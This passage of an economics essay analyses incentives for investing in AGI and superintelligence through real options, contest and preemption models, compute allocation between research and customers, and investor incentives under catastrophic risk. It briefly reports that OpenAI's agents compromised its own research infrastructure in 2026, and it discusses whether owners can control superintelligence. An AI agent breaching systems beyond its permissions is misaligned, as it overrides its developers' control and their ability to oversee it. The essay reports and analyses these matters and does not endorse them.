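Both companies expect to automate AI research much further. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, judges the existing evidence insufficient to forecast how automated AI research will develop. But a developer can justify the investment without fully automating its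 laboratory. In the GPT-5 example, doubling its speed was enough, provided that its rivals did not do the same.

### Whether an owner could profit without control

Aguirre argues that no human institution can reliably control superintelligence. If he is right, companies may have no commercial reason to build it, because a system that ignores its owner's instructions won't necessarily do the work customers are paying for or pass the revenue on to its owner.

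The objection is strongest for a company that already has a profitable AGI business. Let Y be the value of that business, X the profit that superintelligence would add, and c the chance that the company keeps control of it. If losing control would destroy the existing business, and the cost of development is small, going further pays on average only if

X > Y × (1 − c) ÷ c

Suppose the AGI business is worth $2.5 trillion. If the company has a 90% chance of keeping control of superintelligence, building it has to add at least $278 billion to be worth the risk. At a 50% chance it has to add $2.5 trillion, and at 10%, $22.5 trillion. As the chance approaches zero, the required gain grows without limit. This calculation counts only the owner's money, and it assumes that the AGI business would survive if the company stopped short of superintelligence, which a rival's superintelligence might prevent.

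A company could reject Aguirre's conclusion because it thinks control is difficult but possible, especially if AI can help with the research. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for automating research, though it also admits that "we do not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full self-improvement. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Both companies disagree with Aguirre about whether oversight can keep up, but neither is defending a plan to build something it can't control.

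A company might also expect to profit from a system that it controls only partly, as employers profit from staff they can't fully control. This comparison is more reassuring for AGI than for superintelligence, because employees need their wages and can be replaced, while a superintelligence might not need its owner for anything.

Problems with controlling AI have already disrupted developers' work. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and, for two weeks, paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. In August, it placed further restrictions on its Astra model because of possible hacking abilities. The computing power given to Astra-class models in the affected research fell by 59% in a week, but other models used about 85% of what was freed. The restrictions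 therefore held back OpenAI's most advanced work but left few of its chips idle, which kept their cost fairly low.

A company that accepts Aguirre's premise would do best commercially to stop at the most capable system it can still control, but it would struggle to tell when it had reached that point. Each new model might earn more than the last and seem only slightly harder to supervise, and the income would arrive before any serious loss of control. Aguirre's objection is therefore a good reason not to want an uncontrollable superintelligence, but a company may still take the next profitable step towards one.

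## Investing now or waiting when the outcome is uncertain

A company that waits a year to invest in AGI can learn more about how well larger models work, what customers will pay and what chips cost. Waiting is valuable because it may help the company avoid a bad investment, and money spent on research compute can't be recovered. If it could be, the company would have little reason to wait. Economists call the right to invest later, without an obligation to do so, a real option.

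*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives an example. A factory costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory is worth $1,100 on average, so building it now earns an expected profit of $300. The company could instead wait a year and build only if the price rises. It then has a 50% chance of making $850 next year, which is worth $386 today. By waiting, the company gives up its first $100 sale, but it avoids the risk of paying $800 for a factory that turns out to be worth $550.

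Building now is better than waiting only if the factory costs less than $642. If it costs between $642 and $1,100, the project has a positive net present value, but the company should still wait.

### How much a project must be worth

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, derived a rule for projects whose value changes continually. Let W be everything the company expects to receive, which is the left-hand side of the investment condition, p × s × V + R. The company should invest when

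W ≥ I × β ÷ (β − 1)

where β is a number above 1:

β = ½ − (r − δ) ÷ σ² + √( [(r − δ) ÷ σ² − ½]² + 2r ÷ σ² )

Here r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility of W, meaning the standard deviation of its yearly percentage change. The payout rate, δ, is the fraction of W that the company loses with each year of delay. Higher volatility pushes β towards 1, so the company should wait for a larger payoff.

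When r and δ are both 5%, the formula reduces to ½ + √(¼ + 0.1 ÷ σ²). The table applies it to the earlier example, in which a developer spends $1 trillion on AGI worth $50 trillion and earns nothing along the way.

| Volatility | β | Payoff needed per $1 of cost | Chance of success needed if the developer keeps 5% | Chance needed if it keeps 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | $1.00 | 40% | 10% |
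| 20% | 2.16 | $1.86 | 75% | 19% |
| 40% | 1.44 | $3.30 | over 100% | 33% |

If the payoff has a volatility of 40%, the developer that keeps 5% should wait even if it is certain to succeed, because the payoff might still shrink. Pindyck considered a volatility of 20% or 30% conservative for many projects. The payoff from AI is probably more volatile than that, given how sharply Z.ai's shares fell after a single release by a rival.

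But the rule is sensitive to the cost of delay, δ. Raising δ from 5% to 20% cuts the payoff needed to justify investing now, at 40% volatility, from $3.30 to about $1.50. Delay is very expensive for a company selling today's models, which may lead the market for only a few months, but less obviously so for a company whose AGI is years from earning anything.

Uncertainty can also make an opportunity more valuable while making companies slower to use it. Pindyck notes that when oil prices fell in the mid-1980s and became harder to predict, oil companies paid more than ever for the right to drill but spent less on developing their fields. A technology company could likewise pay for a small AGI research team long before it was willing to pay for data centres.

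### Sudden breakthroughs and backlashes

The standard rule assumes that a project's value changes smoothly, but AI's history has been much less orderly. Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, note that investment collapsed after a critical British report in 1973, and that hundreds of AI firms went bankrupt when the boom in expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) ended in the late 1980s. They therefore model the value of AGI research as changing in sudden jumps.

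In the model, a company spends a constant amount C on research each year. After T years the total cost, including interest, is

I(T) = C × (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ r

Spending $100 billion a year on research, with 5% interest, adds up to $568 billion after five years and $1.3 trillion after ten. At any moment the company could either launch what it has and earn some yearly profit or pay for more research. Waiting therefore means continuing to spend, and a longer wait makes the project more expensive.

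The company launches when its potential profit reaches a threshold:

Y* = I(T) × k × β ÷ (β − 1)

where k is the interest rate minus an allowance for how profits should change after launch. The formula for β is different from the earlier one because of the jumps. If β ÷ (β − 1) is 2 and k is 5%, the company needs a profit of $57 billion a year to launch after five years, and $130 billion a year to launch after ten.

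Breakthroughs raise the potential profit and backlashes lower it. Its average yearly change is

u = λ × [b × G − (1 − b) × L]

where λ is the number of jumps a year, b is the share that are breakthroughs, G is the average gain from a breakthrough and L is the average loss from a backlash. Suppose there is one jump every two years, 60% of jumps are breakthroughs, and both kinds average $50 billion. Potential profit then rises by $5 billion a year on average. If backlashes averaged $75 billion instead, it wouldn't rise at all, and the expected wait would be infinite. Even at $5 billion a year, the company falls behind, because its growing costs raise the launch threshold by $10 billion in the first year and by more each year after that. A company that foresaw this shouldn't start.

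More frequent jumps have two opposing effects. If the gains outweigh the losses, potential profit grows faster, which brings the launch forward. But more jumps also add uncertainty, which can raise the threshold and prolong the research. Larger jumps have similar effects. Gries and Naudé therefore find that the overall effect on timing and spending is ambiguous. Their exact conditions for an earlier launch are unreliable because they depend on a higher threshold shortening the expected wait, while the paper's own formula implies that a higher threshold lengthens it.

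If a company expects its profits to jump after launch, for example because people find new uses for the product, it can accept a lower profit at first. Gries and Naudé point out that this could lead it to launch an imperfect prototype that still has safety risks.

Gries and Naudé conclude that AGI will be too slow and expensive for most private entrepreneurs, and that if anyone builds it, it will probably be a government or a very large company such as Google or Alibaba. Their equations alone don't establish this, because they don't estimate the cost of research or the size of the breakthroughs, and with large enough breakthroughs the same model would favour a small company.

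Companies' actions since then fit only part of the conclusion. Google and Alibaba are pursuing AGI, and the cost is far beyond what most entrepreneurs can afford. But OpenAI and Anthropic were much smaller than either in 2022, and xAI didn't yet exist. They raised enormous sums from investors and avoided the choice in the model by selling each generation of AI while working on the next. A company whose sales nearly cover its costs, as Anthropic's do, can survive a long wait for AGI. Nobody has built AGI yet, though, so Gries and Naudé could still be right that it takes longer than most private companies can afford.

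### Reasons not to wait

Waiting is useful only if the company learns something in the meantime. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, distinguishes uncertainty about input prices from uncertainty about how difficult a project is. The company can learn about input prices by waiting, because they change whether or not it builds, but it learns how difficult the project is only by doing the work.

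In one of Pindyck's examples, a company pays $1 to begin a project that will be worth $2.80 when finished. There is a 50% chance that the first dollar is enough and a 50% chance that the project needs another $4. A company that had to finish would spend $3 on average and lose 20 cents. A company that can stop after the first dollar pays $1 for a 50% chance of $2.80, an average profit of 40 cents. This company should start now, because it would learn nothing by waiting.

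An AGI project that is expected to return less than its full cost can still be worth starting if the developer can learn more before spending most of the money. Suppose the developer that keeps 5% of the gain thinks it has a 30% chance of success. It would spend $1 trillion for an expected $750 billion. But if it spent the first $100 billion on research, it might learn whether its chance of success is really 60% or zero. Suppose each is equally likely. If the chance is 60%, the developer spends the other $900 billion and expects to receive $1.5 trillion. If the chance is zero, it stops. Its average gain, after subtracting the initial $100 billion, is $200 billion.

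That gain depends on the developer being free to stop. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about businesses adopting AI, cautions that spending in stages creates a real option only if the company has a credible right to it, a limit on its losses and a genuine decision still to make. If the developer in the example had to commit another $400 billion before seeing the results, it would waste that money half the time, and its average gain would fall to zero. Long compute contracts like Anthropic's can remove much of the benefit of proceeding in stages.

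A company may also be able to learn from another company's spending, as DeepSeek may have done when it matched OpenAI's o1 within months. Once one developer shows that a method works, others know it is worth trying. The need to build in order to learn is therefore a good reason for some company to start, but not necessarily for every company.

Uncertainty about input prices is a reason to wait. In another of Pindyck's examples, a project worth $3.20 costs $3 now and will cost either $2 or $4 next year, with equal probability. Investing now earns 20 cents, while waiting and investing only if the cost falls earns 60 cents on average. AI developers face this kind of uncertainty because chip prices and algorithms keep changing.

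The value of the finished system is also uncertain, and being able to adjust spending can make a developer more cautious about that uncertainty. In *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, Majd and Pindyck (1985) found that for projects that take a long time to build, the ordinary test could lead to gross overinvestment even at moderate levels of uncertainty. They also found that uncertainty reduced investment more when a company could change its spending during the project. Doubts about whether AGI will be profitable may therefore give a developer good reason to slow down, even though doubts about whether it is feasible may be a good reason to start on a small scale.

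Scarce chips and power increase the downside of waiting. Developers have to reserve data centres one to two years in advance, so a company that waits a year for better evidence may be unable to act on it for two or three years. It could rent compute at short notice, but that costs more, as Anthropic has found. An agreement that the developer can cancel, like Anthropic's with SpaceX, is a better compromise because it secures the chips and keeps most of the option to stop.

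Power shortages may not last, though. *AI for AI* (2026) models when to build new generating capacity for data centres, in 100-megawatt units. In the model, investment is concentrated where power is scarce and demand is high, and each addition reduces the revenue from the next. If suppliers behave this way, they will build until a shortage eases, and a developer that signed a long contract at peak prices may regret it.

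### When a rival might move first

A rival can take the opportunity while a company waits. McDonald and Siegel model this as a constant risk that the project suddenly becomes worthless. With a 20% risk each year, the payoff needed to justify investing now at 40% volatility falls from $3.30 to about $1.75 per dollar of cost. If the company expects a rival to arrive in a year on average, it falls to about $1.30. But this model treats the rival's arrival as random, when the rival is making a similar calculation about when to invest.

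Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, analysed what happens when each company responds to the other. Suppose two companies are deciding when to enter a market. Because the technology is improving, entering first is worth $4 billion in year 2, $6 billion in year 3, $8 billion in year 4 and $10 billion in year 5. Entering second is always worth $4 billion. A company with no rival would wait until year 5 and get $10 billion. But if one of two rivals plans to enter in year 5, the other does better to enter in year 4 and get $8 billion than to come second. The first then does better to enter in year 3, and so on back to year 2, when entering first is worth no more than entering second. The threat of preemption, or acting early to get ahead of a rival, therefore costs the leader $6 billion.

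Fudenberg and Tirole found that two competing companies' equal payoffs don't generally extend to races with more companies. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) shows that with more than two companies, several may invest at about the same time. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that two rivals can both wait and adopt the technology late if the gain from going first is small enough.

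*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) combines the incentive to preempt a rival with the value of waiting. Two companies can each start a research project that succeeds at a random time, and the first to succeed wins a prize whose value keeps changing. The table applies the formulas from Weeds's working paper to projects that each cost $1 trillion and take five years on average to succeed. The interest rate is 5%, and the prize neither gains nor loses value on average. Each entry is the value the prize must reach before the company starts.

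| | 40% volatility | 60% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| A company with no rival | $4.1 trillion | $6.8 trillion |
| The first of two rivals | $1.6 trillion | $12.2 trillion |
| The second of two rivals | $3.9 trillion | $12.2 trillion |

At 40% volatility, competition makes the first company start much earlier than is good for it. At 60%, both companies wait until the prize is nearly twice as large as a company with no rival would require. They wait because whoever starts also brings the other into the race. Once one company is doing the research, the other could lose the prize at any moment, so it has less reason to wait. The leader's head start is then short, and both companies pay for a race that only one can win. Weeds compares the companies to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone breaks away near the end.

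Mutual delay is more likely if the prize is more volatile, success takes longer or interest rates are higher. If success comes almost immediately, preemption removes the value of waiting, and the leader starts as soon as it expects to break even. Mutual delay also depends on each company expecting the other to wait. Even at 60% volatility, a company that expects its rival to start early would do better to start first. Weeds assumes that the companies will settle on delay because both are better off that way.

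How much preemption matters for AGI depends on what the second company to build it gets. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) assumes it gets approximately nothing, which leaves very little value in waiting. But followers in AI have repeatedly caught up within months, and distillation helps them do it cheaply. *Innovation in a generalized timing game* (Smirnov and Wait, 2013) discusses models in which the follower earns more than the leader because it can enter with a better product or lower costs. Tan's assumption would be more realistic if recursive self-improvement gave the first company a growing lead.

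Companies can no longer all wait to start work on AGI, because several have already begun. They could still all hold off on superintelligence if building it required a separate, very expensive project that nobody had started. Secrecy might prolong the wait, since Hopenhayn and Squintani find that rivals hold off for longer when they can't see each other's progress. But if developers reach superintelligence by gradually automating their ordinary research, there may never be a clear starting point at which they could all wait.

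## How competition between developers changes spending

Several companies are already working on AGI, so how much each should spend depends on what the others do. Economists call this a contest, in which every entrant pays its costs but only one or a few win the prize. A rival's spending hurts a company even if the rival also fails, because it lowers the company's chance of winning.

### A contest for one prize

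In this section V is the prize, meaning what the winner keeps, and not the technology's value to everyone. Suppose a company spends x while its rivals spend Y in total, and its chance of winning is x ÷ (x + Y), as if each dollar bought one lottery ticket. Its expected profit is

V × x ÷ (x + Y) − x

One more dollar raises its expected winnings by V × Y ÷ (x + Y)², and the company stops when that falls to a dollar. If n equal companies all reason this way, Y is (n − 1) × x, and each of them spends

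x = (n − 1)V ÷ n²

Each wins with probability 1/n, so its expected profit is V ÷ n².

| Companies | Each spends | All spend together | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% of V | 50% of V | 25% of V |
| 3 | 22% | 67% | 11% |
| 4 | 19% | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 16% | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 9% | 90% | 1% |

Four companies together spend three quarters of the prize, and each expects a profit of one sixteenth of it. A developer that kept 5% of a $50 trillion gain would have a prize of $2.5 trillion. For a prize that size, each of the four companies spends $469 billion, with an expected profit of $156 billion and a 75% chance of losing everything it spent.

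As more companies compete, each spends less, although total spending rises. That can change when companies also choose how fast to develop AI. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that under some assumptions each developer races harder when there are more of them, partly because each bears a smaller part of the shared danger.

Companies with higher costs may not enter at all. Suppose three companies pay $1 for each lottery ticket and a fourth, with worse researchers or more expensive chips, pays $2. The first three spend a total of two thirds of the prize's value on tickets. The fourth company's first ticket would then add only $1.50 to its expected winnings, so it stays out unless it can get tickets for less than that. Against five equal rivals the limit falls to $1.25, so when there are many rivals, even a modest cost disadvantage is enough to keep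 a company out.

In the lottery, a company that spends less than its rivals can still win, whereas in an all-pay auction the biggest spender always wins and the losers still pay. No company in the auction can settle on a fixed amount, because a rival could beat it by spending a dollar more. Equal rivals therefore randomize how much they spend. On average, their combined spending equals the value of the prize, so none expects a profit.

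Unequal rivals keep more of the prize between them than equal ones do. Suppose one of two companies has to spend twice as much as the other to make the same progress. If the stronger company spends half the prize's value, the weaker one would have to spend more than the prize is worth to beat it. The stronger company can therefore be sure of winning at that level of spending, so its expected profit is half the prize's value. Together, the two companies spend only half the prize's value on average. *All-Pay Contests* (Siegel, 2008) gives a general formula for what each player earns in such contests and lists research races among the examples. *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action* (Chowdhury, 2022), a survey of contest theory, reports that low effort is common when rivals are unequal.

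AI research is probably somewhere between the lottery and the auction. Money helps a great deal, but DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 on a much smaller budget. Even a small shift towards the auction would raise spending significantly. In the lottery, doubling a company's spending doubles its odds against each rival. If doubling it multiplied those odds by 2.5 instead, four equal companies would together spend almost as much as the prize is worth. So if larger training runs gave more predictable results, the contest could become less profitable for every company.

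### Naudé and Dimitri's AGI race

The lottery leaves out the possibility that nobody wins. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, add it by giving each team this chance of building a dominant AGI:

a × x ÷ (b + x + y)

Here x is the team's research effort, y is its rival's, and a is the best chance the team could have with its technology. The difficulty of the research is represented by b, which is why a team can fail even without a rival.

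Their teams don't maximise profit. They want the highest possible chance of winning, as long as they expect to break even. More effort always raises that chance, so each team spends until its expected profit is zero. If the prize is worth V and a unit of effort costs c, the most effort a team can afford is

a × V ÷ c − b − y

Each unit of the rival's effort, y, reduces what the team can afford by one unit. Naudé and Dimitri call a × V ÷ c − b a team's competition coefficient (they set V to 1). The team with the larger coefficient can therefore spend enough to keep the other from entering.

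For example, suppose the prize is $1 trillion, a is 50% for both teams and b is 100 billion units. Team A pays $1 per unit and team B pays $1.25. A's coefficient is 400 billion and B's is 300 billion. The first row of the table shows the result when both teams want to win, and the other rows show the results when the teams' aims are different.

| Aims | A spends | B spends | A's chance | B's chance |
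|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both want to win | $400 billion | nothing | 40% | 0% |
| A wants profit, B wants to win | $80 billion | $275 billion | 10% | 27.5% |
| Both want profit | $121 billion | $96 billion | 20% | 13% |

In the second row, the weaker team is more likely to win because it is willing to give up all its expected profit, while A isn't. Naudé and Dimitri don't work out the third row, which shows how much their result depends on the teams' aims. When both teams want profit, both enter, and they spend a little over half of what A alone spends when it only wants to win.

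A company's motives matter to rivals deciding how much to spend. Altman's remark that it didn't matter how much money OpenAI burned suggests that the company puts winning ahead of profit. A profit-seeking rival that believed him should plan to spend less.

Naudé and Dimitri also consider a second prize for a team that builds something valuable but not dominant. Suppose it is worth $200 billion and A's best chance of getting it is 50%. A can now afford to spend $500 billion instead of $400 billion. Its chance of building AGI rises only slightly, from 40% to just under 42%, because its technology still limits what the extra money can do. (The paper's formula gives 50%, but it mistakenly counts the expected value of the second prize as an extra chance of AGI.)

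### The field in 2026

In 2018, Naudé and Dimitri put the number of serious contenders at no more than about six and expected it to stay small. That was a good forecast. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers the five developers that Epoch AI believes have the most compute, all of them American, and also counts the leading Chinese laboratories as part of the frontier because of their models' abilities.

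The evidence behind the forecast was weaker. Naudé and Dimitri pointed to machine learning patents, where Amazon, IBM and Google were far ahead. Of those three, only Google is among the five, and IBM has given up on large models. Their model also predicts a single team unless two or more are exactly tied, whereas the field has several developers of very different sizes. The basic contest model fits the field better because, in it, a company with somewhat higher costs still enters but spends less.

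The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of each developer's compute at the end of 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The last column assumes that the five developers are in the lottery contest and that compute is their tickets. It shows how much higher than OpenAI's another developer's costs would have to be to explain its smaller share.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | Share of the five | Implied extra cost |
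|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 28% | none |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 26% | 4% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 19% | 13% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 16% | 17% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 10% | 26% |

On this calculation, a sixth company would stay out if its costs were about 40% above OpenAI's. The numbers are very rough, because Google DeepMind's compute could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents and the totals include chips that serve customers. But they suggest that fairly small differences in cost could produce a field this unequal.

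Today's product revenue resembles the second prize in Naudé and Dimitri's model, since several developers can earn it without building AGI. Their prediction that such a prize would increase investment looks right, because developers' spending on compute has grown along with their sales. Sales also give developers cash and make it easier to raise more. The model leaves this out and assumes that teams can always pay for any investment they expect to break even on.

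Competition for customers could also weaken the incentive to build better models. In *Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI and renewable energy, two developers choose how capable to make their models and then compete on price. Competition can make their revenue rise more slowly with capability than a single developer's would. The contest for AGI does not have this effect because its prize is fixed.

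### Research and customers need the same chips

A developer can use a chip for research or to serve customers, but not for both at once. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats the value of the service as the quality of the model multiplied by the compute that customers use. A developer that cuts its customers' share of compute from 50% to 40% therefore needs a model that is 25% better to provide the same value. Customers can use only so much compute, and chips beyond that limit are better used for research.

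Developers have divided their compute in quite different ways. The table covers only spending on compute. The OpenAI figure for 2024 compares its $5 billion of research compute with the $6.8 billion of cloud spending reported in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The latest Anthropic figure comes from *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), and the others are based on Epoch AI's work.

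| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | 5% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 79% | 21% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 74% | about 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | over two thirds | under a third |

OpenAI's research compute grew by more than half in 2025, even though customers took a much larger share of the total, because its cloud spending rose from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion. At Anthropic, research seems to have taken a larger share of compute in 2026, while sales were growing even faster. The size of that change is uncertain because the Anthropic figures for the two years come from different kinds of estimate.

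Anthropic's accounts also show how much research its customers can pay for. If serving customers took up less than a third of its compute bill in the first half of 2026, each dollar of compute used to serve them brought in more than $5 of revenue. After paying for staff and sales, Anthropic could still rent more compute for research with the remaining revenue than it used to serve them.

A developer can use its revenue to get more compute only if there are more chips to rent. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A developer that is short of chips this month has to limit compute for either its customers or its researchers, or pay a premium for short-term compute. Over a year or two, it can use its revenue to pay for more data centres, which makes the conflict between customers' and researchers' needs much less serious.

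Gan's model estimates how much time a developer loses by giving compute to customers instead of research. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a developer that puts half its compute into research gets through this period in 18 months, while one that puts in a quarter takes about 22. The delay is short because the model assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress. Four months could still be a serious disadvantage, since it is as long as the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, which Epoch AI has put at four months since January 2026.

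What customers want matters as well as how much compute they use. Making a chatbot cheaper to run for free users, or building an assistant that plans a weekend's baking, may do little for AGI. But companies that buy coding agents reward many of the abilities that AI research needs. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers, each spending at least $100,000, supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. Commercial pressure has therefore probably pulled Anthropic away from AGI less than it has pulled OpenAI, which serves around a billion people.

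That could change if Anthropic's sales slowed and its fixed commitments squeezed its margins, as Kahn warned in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Anthropic would then have plenty of spare chips for research but would also need to find customers for them quickly.

### The danger of investing too little

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". One reason he gave was that Google could find other uses for data centres it didn't need for AI. On a podcast in September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that building too slowly was the greater risk, because a company that did so would miss the most important new technology if superintelligence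 came early.

Their argument doesn't require AGI to be likely soon. Let O be the loss from building too much if it comes late, and U the loss from building too little if it comes early. Building is the better bet if the chance that it comes early is above

O ÷ (O + U)

If a company would lose $200 billion by overinvesting and $1 trillion by underinvesting, investing is worthwhile on average as long as the chance that demand will justify it is above 17%. This argument is much stronger for Google and Meta than for a company that couldn't survive the $200 billion loss. Anthropic could go bankrupt if it overestimated demand, so its potential loss from overinvesting includes the value of the whole company.

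The fear of losing an existing business can lead companies to enter a contest in which they all expect to lose money. Suppose four companies compete for a $1 trillion prize, and any company that doesn't win, including one that stays out, loses $200 billion of its current business. Winning is worth $1.2 trillion more than losing, so each company spends three sixteenths of that, or $225 billion. On average, each ends up $125 billion worse off than before the contest. Each still enters because it would lose $200 billion by staying out.

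All four would gain if they could agree to spend less. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's stock filing to mean that the company won't slow down on its own and that most of its proposals for pacing AI development have to apply across the industry. One would expect this position from a company that is going faster than it would like because of its rivals. It is only weak evidence that Anthropic is in that situation, though, because a company gives up very little by offering to slow down if everyone else does.

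Optimism about superintelligence could also explain the spending, and chief executives' statements don't distinguish its effect from that of rivalry. Zuckerberg's fear of being left behind, for example, makes sense only if superintelligence might be close and very valuable. When the competition is modeled as a contest for a prize, rivalry determines what fraction of the prize's perceived value companies spend, and that perceived value depends on their optimism.

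Five equal companies competing for a prize together spend 80% of its value, so a prize worth $1.25 trillion, after allowing for the chance that nobody succeeds, is enough to explain $1 trillion of spending. That is half the $2.5 trillion prize in the earlier example. Developers also need chips for customers they already have, so some of the spending isn't part of the contest.

Rivalry also can't explain why companies in similar positions spend so differently. Apple competes with Google and could lose business to a rival with AGI, yet it has kept its capital expenditure roughly flat. Apple may expect less from AGI, or expect to be able to buy it from someone else.

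In Gan's model, competition between developers accounts for most of their haste. This apparently stronger evidence for rivalry depends on how Gan sets the strength of competition. Gan assumes that developers put half their compute into research, then chooses the strength of competition that produces that share. If developers spend that much on research partly because they are too optimistic, the model's estimate of competition will include the effect of their optimism.

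Rivalry is a good explanation for why developers accept such thin profits and are reluctant to slow down, but optimism better explains which companies take part and why they spend so much.

### How the most optimistic company can set the pace

In the basic contest, only the ratio of a company's cost to its estimate of the prize matters, so a company that thinks the prize is twice as large spends exactly as if its costs were half as high. The differences in compute between the five developers could therefore come from their beliefs about the prize instead of their costs. If OpenAI and xAI had the same costs, for example, OpenAI would only have to value the prize 26% more highly than xAI to explain the difference in their compute.

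An optimist's effect on its rivals depends on how much it spends. A company that faces total rival spending of Y does best to spend

√(V × Y) − Y

A company with no rival needs to spend almost nothing. If the prize is $1 trillion and a newcomer spends $10 billion, the company should spend $90 billion. If the newcomer spends $40 billion, the company should spend $160 billion, and at $250 billion it should match the newcomer exactly. If the newcomer spends more than that, the company should start to cut back, so that when the newcomer spends $640 billion, the company should spend only $160 billion. A small, optimistic company can therefore get a much larger one to start spending heavily, even if the larger one still thinks the prize is worth only $1 trillion.

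Companies that become more optimistic about the prize can drive the others out. Suppose four companies with equal costs each spend $188 billion competing for a $1 trillion prize. If one comes to believe the prize is worth $2 trillion, it raises its spending to $490 billion, and the other three cut theirs to $122 billion each. If two believe this, they spend $500 billion each and the other two drop out. If the prize is actually worth $1 trillion, the two optimists will together have spent its full value and will make no profit on average.

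The companies that remain are likely to be the ones that overestimated the prize. Suppose each company's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between half and one and a half times the true value. A single company's estimate is right on average, but the highest of four averages 30% too high, and the highest of nine 40%. A careful company would lower its own estimate when it saw that its rivals were cautious. Economists call the failure to do this the winner's curse.

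Developers are short of chips, so those that were optimistic enough to build or reserve data centres early have so far been right about the demand for today's models. The shortage is much weaker evidence of how much they would gain from building AGI.

Optimistic developers can keep increasing their spending for some time, because they can still outbid other users of AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers together probably used less than half. If optimists bid up the price of chips, more cautious developers have to pay more too. But a company that owns chips can profit from its rivals' optimism, as SpaceX now does by renting some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

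## Why the risk of catastrophe may not deter developers

In an ordinary contest the losers lose only what they spent, but AGI could do far greater harm to everyone, as Anthropic has warned its prospective shareholders. Several economists have found reasons why a company that believes this might not slow down. Their models differ mainly on what would happen if one company held back.

### Investors and outcomes in which money is worthless

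In 2012 the economist James Miller pointed out in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* that investors have no financial reason to care about outcomes in which money loses its value. In his simplified picture, a company that tries to build AGI may fail and lose its investors' money, make them extremely rich, or build an AGI that quickly makes money worthless, perhaps by ending scarcity or by killing everyone. If money becomes worthless, all investors end up in the same position, whatever they bought.

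Suppose a company has a 1% chance of returning 50 times the investment and a 99% chance of returning nothing. Each dollar brings back 50 cents on average, so this is a bad bet. Now suppose the company switches to a more dangerous method, which turns 90 of those 99 percentage points of failure into catastrophe. The chance of riches is still 1%, but money keeps its value in only 10% of cases, and the company succeeds in a tenth of those. If money still matters, each dollar therefore brings back $5 on average. In general the average return, given that money still matters, is

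q × M ÷ (1 − k)

where q is the chance of success, M is the multiple it pays and k is the chance that money becomes worthless. The investment looks better as k rises, although nobody is any more likely to get rich. Miller concluded that such a company might deliberately make its software incompatible with methods for keeping AGI friendly.

The argument works only for disasters that make money worthless. If such disasters account for just 30 of the 90 points, and the other 60 are outcomes that bankrupt the company but leave the economy intact, the average return is 71 cents on the dollar and the investment is again a bad one.

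Investors presumably want to stay alive too. In *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, Muehlhauser asked why they would fund something that might destroy everything. Miller replied that a small investor can hardly affect the danger, because someone else will probably supply the money and another company will probably pursue AGI if this one doesn't. A self-interested investor should therefore consider only how much their own money changes the chance of disaster. Suppose an investor values staying alive at $10 million, and investing $10,000 raises the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. The added danger is equivalent to losing $100. In this example, the investment brings in an average of $5,000 in outcomes where money matters, compared with $1,000 for keeping the cash, so the danger barely affects the decision.

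The economist Robin Hanson, whose reply appears with Miller's chapter, accepted Miller's logic but thought his assumptions were extreme. Miller had imagined a single company that builds the whole system at once and remakes the world overnight. Hanson expected an industry of companies, each making small improvements to a small part of the system. He also expected private companies to take on ambitious AI projects more readily than public ones. Most private companies have a controlling shareholder, who would probably consider outcomes that make money worthless. Miller conceded that his analysis is useless to anyone who thinks a sudden leap in intelligence is unlikely enough, though he saw a significant chance of a leap that takes only days.

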